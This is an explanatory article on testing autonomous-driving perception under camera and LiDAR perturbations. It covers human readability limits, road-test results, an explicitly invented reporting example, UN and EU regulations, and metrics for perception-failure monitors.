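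Testers can recover some of this information by converting the steering commands into a path. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) made this conversion with simple models of how a vehicle moves. Errors in the resulting paths correlated better with closed-loop success than errors in the individual commands did. The conversion needs no new driving because a model-level test has already recorded the commands.

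Even path errors are not enough to predict driving failures, because small deviations can build up over a long route, as *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) suggests. In *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot, a variant of the driving model trained for longer on recordings had the smallest path error in its group but added the most failures for which the car was at fault. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore recommends backing any claim about a driving system with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

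Lambertenghi and colleagues also calculated how well the recordings predicted the road results. MSE and failure rate had a moderate rank correlation of 0.56. None of the five worst combinations of perturbation and level by MSE were among the five worst by failure rate.

That last result is less damning than it sounds. If each level had only one drive, as the table implies, its failure rate is either 0% or 100%, and 36 combinations tie for worst. Even if all five of the worst combinations from the recordings had failed on the street, five chosen at random from those 36 would include none of them about 45% of the time. The correlation also leaves out the mild levels that nobody drove. Errors and failures were probably both rare there, so including those levels might well have raised the correlation.

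### LiDAR has no obvious human limit

Speed was a bigger obstacle for LiDAR perturbations, since 11 of the 31 could exceed the limit of 0.2 seconds per point cloud. One of these, a snow effect from *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for recorded data, took about 36 seconds per point cloud.

The other 20 perturbations were tested on the road at up to three levels. The car failed with 16 of them at the strongest level, 14 at the middle level and 6 at the weakest. These counts assume that the last entry for each perturbation in the table is the strongest level, as the order of testing requires, although the paper's text numbers some LiDAR levels in the opposite order. The count of six doesn't depend on this assumption, because the car failed with those perturbations at all three levels.

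Lowering the maximum within this range would therefore never bring the LiDAR count to zero, although it does for the camera. But we can't conclude from these results that LiDAR is the more fragile sensor, because the systems behind the two sensors differ and level 1 of a LiDAR perturbation isn't necessarily as strong as level 1 of a camera perturbation.

The human limit at least offers a common standard for camera images, because people drive by sight, but they don't drive by looking at point clouds. If a tester displayed a point cloud on a screen and asked people to mark the cars, the answers would depend on the colours, the viewing angle and the viewers' practice with such displays. The answers also wouldn't show what a human driver could manage on the same road.

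Beemelmanns and colleagues set their three levels by physical or sensor values instead. Their fog levels correspond to visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres, and their snow levels to 5, 35 and 70 millimetres of snowfall per hour. For a failing scanner, they keep 16, 8 or 4 of the original 32 laser beams. These values are easy to compare with weather records or a sensor's fault list, but they don't show whether a point cloud still contains the object the system has to find.

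Suppose the LiDAR's 32 beams are 1.3 degrees apart vertically. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres away takes up about 4.9 degrees, so three or four beams hit them. With only 4 evenly spaced beams left, the gaps grow to more than 10 degrees, and all the beams miss the pedestrian about half the time. The detection program isn't at fault for missing a pedestrian whom no beam has hit, though the vehicle as a whole can be if it doesn't detect that most of its beams are gone. A LiDAR tester could therefore use geometry to set the maximum intensity at the point where a chosen object, at a chosen distance, still returns a minimum number of points.

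Detection scores on recordings predicted the car's failures even less well for LiDAR than steering errors did for the camera. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the share of the original detections that remained under each perturbation. With L-C-III, 96% remained on average, yet the car failed at all three levels. With L-B-II, only 74% remained, but the car completed the route at the strongest level.

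They suspect that flickering is the cause. During the drives, nearby vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections and came back, which can destabilize the planner or leave it no time to react. The recording contains five point clouds per second, and at 20 km/h the car covers 1.1 metres between one and the next. If a parked car is in view for 100 point clouds and is missed in only three in a row, its detection rate is 97%, but the test car travels more than 3 metres without detecting it. The longest gap in detection would be more useful than the overall detection rate, and testers can calculate it from the same recordings.

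### One street at 20 km/h

These counts come from one car on one street at one speed. DAVE-2 was also trained on the same route, in a different season, so it may have performed better there than it would have on an unfamiliar street.

Higher speeds would probably lower the intensity at which failures begin. If a steering error bends the car's path by a curvature κ and lasts for a time t, the car moves sideways by roughly

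$$y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,(vt)^2$$

At 50 km/h, an error of the same size and duration moves the car 6.25 times as far sideways as at 20 km/h. A perturbation that the car tolerates at level 5 on this street could cause a failure at a lower level in ordinary town traffic.

Testers can't simply use a simulator to cover the speeds and roads missing from the vehicle tests. Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, summarises an earlier comparison in which models like DAVE-2 failed in simulation but succeeded on the road, while systems built in stages did the opposite. The perturbation levels at which the two systems on this car begin to fail may therefore shift in different directions between simulator and road.

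Real weather could also be harder than its artificial version. The car completed its route with artificial raindrops at level 5, the highest, but with real raindrops it failed all three drives, after 35% to 61% of the route. The drives with real raindrops used the longer route, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a pass at level 5 doesn't prove the car can cope with rain.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained DAVE-2 further, adding one altered copy of each training image with a randomly chosen perturbation and level. The retrained model completed all 15 drives, which covered normal conditions, wet ground, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops, while the original completed 4. So artificial perturbations can be useful in training even when they are a poor measure of real weather. As in the simulator study, they didn't train a comparison model equally on clean images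 or train separately on mild and strong levels, so the result doesn't show how high the maximum level should be for training.

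## Reporting the range and treating failures beyond it

Another tester needs the exact settings to repeat a perturbation test. Readers also need to see the images at the maximum intensity, and know who judged them readable, so they can assess whether that maximum is appropriate.

### What to put on record

The record for one perturbation fits in a table. This one describes a test of two emergency braking systems in simulated fog, and every entry is invented:

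| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Perturbation | Fog by Koschmieder's law, applied to linear brightness, with distances from the simulator |
| Code | In-house program, version 2.3, settings file attached |
| Visibility at levels 1 to 5 | 300, 150, 100, 75 and 60 m |
| Images | 1,280 × 720 pixels, not cropped before they reach the model |
| Human task | Say within one second whether the car must brake |
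| Viewing conditions | Still images 30 cm wide, seen from 60 cm |
| Pass rule | At least 90% correct at this level and at every weaker one |
| Assessors | 30 licensed drivers from outside the company, who had not seen the clear images |
| Answers at the maximum | 276 of 300 correct (92%) |
| Agreement | Average kappa of 0.64 on 20 shared images |
| Example images | The easiest, a typical and the hardest scene at 60 m, each with its clear original |
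| Order of drives | Every level on every road, with no early stopping |

For noise, the record also needs the random seed, the number that lets the program produce the same random values again.

Shrinking an example image to fit the page can make a perturbation look weaker than it was. If a 1,280-pixel-wide image appears at a width of 320 pixels, each printed pixel averages 16 original ones. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise then falls from 0.38 to about 0.10, ignoring clipping, so readers see noise between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C, while the model received level 5. Testers should publish the full-size file, or a crop at the original pixel size, without lossy compression.

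The order of drives matters because some tests skip levels, as the road study did after a pass at level 5. A results table should mark skipped levels "not driven" instead of showing a pass.

### Moving the maximum one level each way

If the 300 answers in the invented record are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% rate runs from about 89% to 95%, so the true rate could be just below the 90% that the rule requires. The tester should therefore show how the results would change if the maximum were one level too high or too low.

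It is easiest to keep the existing levels and remove or add one at the top. The result for the lower maximum then needs no new drives, and the result for the higher one needs drives at a single extra level. Here are the invented results, with 20 drives for each system at each level:

| Level | Visibility | People correct | System A: collisions | System B: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 99% | 0 | 0 |
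| 2 | 150 m | 98% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 m | 97% | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 75 m | 95% | 3 | 4 |
| 5 (maximum) | 60 m | 92% | 8 | 6 |
| 6 (extra) | 50 m | 81% | 15 | 9 |

With the chosen maximum, A has 12 collisions in 100 drives and B has 13. With the maximum at level 4, A has 4 and B has 7, and with the maximum at level 6, A has 27 and B has 22. The tester shouldn't name a winner, because the order depends on the maximum. If one system had led clearly under all three maxima, readers could have accepted the ranking without agreeing on exactly where people stop being able to see.

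### What readability proves

The argument for a human limit is that if nearly everyone can tell from an image that the car must brake, the image contains enough information to make that decision. A system that doesn't brake has failed to use that information, and its manufacturer can't blame the failure on fog.

However, a system may still be at fault when it fails on an image that people can't read. The image may contain information that a model can use even though people can't, and if it doesn't, the car still has to act.

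Shen and colleagues found evidence for the first possibility. DINOv2-Giant, DeiT-B and a variant of ConvNeXt-L, three of the 21 models they compared with people under Gaussian noise, were more accurate than people once Δv exceeded 0.85. None was as accurate as people over the whole range. Across all perturbations together, the models' leads over people were mostly tiny, and models were furthest behind on blurred images.

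To keep the leads separate from the deficits, Shen and colleagues use two scores. If s_h(v) and s_m(v) are the accuracy of people and of the model at visual change v, and the superscript + means that negative differences count as zero, then:

$$\mathrm{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 (s_h - s_m)^+\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_h\,dv}, \qquad \mathrm{MRSI} = \frac{\int_0^1 (s_m - s_h)^+\,dv}{\int_0^1 s_m\,dv}$$

The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) is 1 if the model never does worse than people. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) is 0 if it never does better. For a standard ResNet-50 under frost, HMRI was 0.521 and MRSI was 0.011, and further training on altered images raised them to 0.690 and 0.025. Safety tests need to keep the two scores separate because doing better than people on badly degraded images can't make up for missing a pedestrian anyone could see.

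The human scores come from people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, so the models' lead might shrink or disappear if people had longer to look. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well have a larger lead. The three best models also gave more consistent answers than people throughout the range, but that comparison favours the models because it checks each model's answers against its own earlier ones and each person's answers against someone else's.

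A manufacturer might claim that its system can drive safely on images that people can't read. A tester can check this with pairs of scenes that are identical except that one contains a pedestrian. If the model reports a pedestrian in 80% of the scenes that have one and in 5% of those that don't, it must be getting information from the images. A rate of 80% in both would mean that its reports don't depend on whether a pedestrian is present.

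Even a real advantage may not extend to other conditions. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise can fail to help with another. The manufacturer should therefore have to prove its claim on perturbations that the model hasn't trained on. The human limit then remains the minimum that every system must handle, and a system that can handle more gets separate credit.

### Removing unreadable images from the score

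Another response is to delete unreadable images from the test, as Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 pictures, in which a program chooses tiny pixel changes to mislead a particular model. Each pixel value could change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

Their best model classified 73.71% of 10,000 attacked pictures correctly. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, then labelled the 2,629 pictures it got wrong. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one of the people did so with high confidence. Excluding the 727 invalid pictures raised the model's score to 79.49%.

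A cap on pixel changes therefore doesn't guarantee a readable image. The cap of 8 is about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, well below the σ of 0.08 at ImageNet-C's mildest noise level. Random noise that weak would rarely hide anything, but an attack program places its changes where they do the most damage. Testers who let a program optimise individual pixels need to check the finished images as well as the strength setting.

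In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images "deceptive" because they clearly show an object of the wrong class. A driving test should exclude such images, because it would be unfair to expect a system to detect a cyclist in a picture that now convincingly shows an empty road.

The team labelled only the images that the model got wrong. This could inflate a driving system's score, because unreadable images that it guessed correctly would still count. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images are unreadable, and the system is right on 700 of the 800 readable images and 100 of the unreadable ones. Removing only the unreadable failures gives a score of 800 out of 900, or 88.9%. Removing all the unreadable images gives 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. Assessors should judge both the images the system got right and those it got wrong,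 without knowing which are which.

Deleting unreadable images makes sense in a recognition test, because nobody can say what the right labels are. In a test of a car, it discards evidence of what happens when mud, glare or thick fog stops the camera from providing useful images, as happens on real roads.

### What a careful driver would do

Regulators also compare automated cars with human drivers, but on risk and behaviour rather than eyesight. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. For collision risks that the text doesn't spell out, the system must reduce the danger at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The amended text raises the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and requires the system to adapt its speed to bad weather.

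The 2021 text also requires the car to detect what is at least 46 metres ahead. A tester can use this distance to choose a fog level for the test images. At a visibility of 100 metres, for example, an object 46 metres away keeps about 25% of its contrast, and the tester can check whether the system still detects it.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which applies to fully automated vehicles, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable situation. Its examples of critical conditions include "heavy rain or low sunlight glaring cameras", so a manufacturer must account for poor images.

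Under the same regulation, the car must recognise the limits of its operating conditions, including rain, snow, fog and light. When it reaches them, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest possible place. The manufacturer sets these limits, and the performance requirements specify no fog density or noise level at which the manoeuvre must happen. These requirements are from the 2022 text. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026, so manufacturers need to work from the consolidated version.

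According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the UN adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. One of them, draft Regulation 185, is still open to objection. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

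UN News (2026) reports that under UN rules, automated driving must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, for an authority or assessor to review. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules don't prescribe fixed tests. The manufacturer must therefore choose its image intensities and defend them.

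The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, raised concerns about the human-driver requirement while the rules were still in draft. It wants requirements that people can assess and verify. The concern is reasonable, since "competent and careful" is no more precise than "readable" until someone names a task and a pass rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the comparison with a human driver, and no approach would be presumed better than the others.

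A measured human limit could form part of that explanation if the participants resemble careful drivers. Online workers who may never have driven are a weak basis for such a limit. The limit could cover only part of the comparison, because a careful driver who can no longer see the road slows down or stops. The legal standard therefore still applies to images beyond the human limit.

### A second tally

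Testers should count results beyond the human limit separately and apply a different pass rule to them. The system must drive correctly to pass in the main tally, but beyond the limit it must instead detect that its perception is inadequate and slow down or stop safely.

Existing pass rules don't allow for this. The simulator study by Lambertenghi and colleagues set a time limit, so a car that sensibly stopped in fog too thick to see through would have failed.

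The perturbation also has to begin while the car is moving. If the fog is there from the first image, a car can pass the test by never setting off. The tester should include both sudden changes, such as a splash of mud, and gradual ones, such as a fog bank that thickens over several seconds. The EU regulation requires a car to anticipate leaving its operating conditions, which it can do only if the change is gradual.

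"Slow down" needs a number. The car should be able to stop within the distance at which it can still reliably detect an obstacle. If v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its deceleration, the stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The EU regulation aims for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² during a minimal risk manoeuvre. At that deceleration, and with an assumed reaction time of half a second, a car needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it can detect a pedestrian only up to 20 metres away, it should slow to about 39 km/h. In the invented fog test, System A avoided a collision in 5 of its 20 drives at level 6. Those drives pass the second tally only if the car had slowed enough, not if it kept going at 50 km/h and avoided the collision by chance.

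To respond in time, the car needs a monitor that detects when its perception is failing. *EvoEye* (2026), a paper on safety monitors for automated driving, uses one such monitor, SelfOracle, as a baseline. SelfOracle uses a neural network that has learned to reproduce ordinary driving images, so a poor reproduction, measured as a high reconstruction error, suggests that the current image is unlike them. It predicts driving failures from this error, smoothed over time. The smoothing should stop one odd frame from raising an alarm but can also delay a real warning.

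An unfamiliar image can still be readable. A detector may flag a greyscale image that is clear enough for anyone to drive with, and it may accept dense fog because its training images included plenty of it. Testers shouldn't reward a detector for flagging every perturbed image. An unnecessary stop within the human limit is a failure and should be counted in the main results.

*EvoEye* also uses two baselines that work from the positions and speeds of vehicles. One calculates the time to a collision, and the other checks fixed safety rules. Both can warn of danger in clear weather, but they can't warn about a pedestrian if they get position data from the same camera that missed the pedestrian. A simulator can hide this weakness by giving them the true positions, so the tester should make sure they receive only what the car's own sensors detect.

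The paper scores monitors by precision, the share of warnings that were justified, and recall, the share of dangerous cases that triggered a warning. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score depends on how many readable drives the test contains. Suppose a monitor responds in 45 of 50 unreadable drives and raises a false alarm in 2% of readable ones. With 950 readable drives, it raises 19 false alarms, so precision is 70% and F1 is 0.79. With 50 readable drives, the same monitor raises one false alarm, so precision is 98% and F1 is 0.94. Testers should therefore report recall and the false alarm rate separately.

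*EvoEye* calculates its scores for single frames and for whole scenarios, and a driving test needs both. A monitor could flag 90% of the frames in a 20-second stretch of unreadable video and still miss the first two seconds. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 28 metres before the warning.
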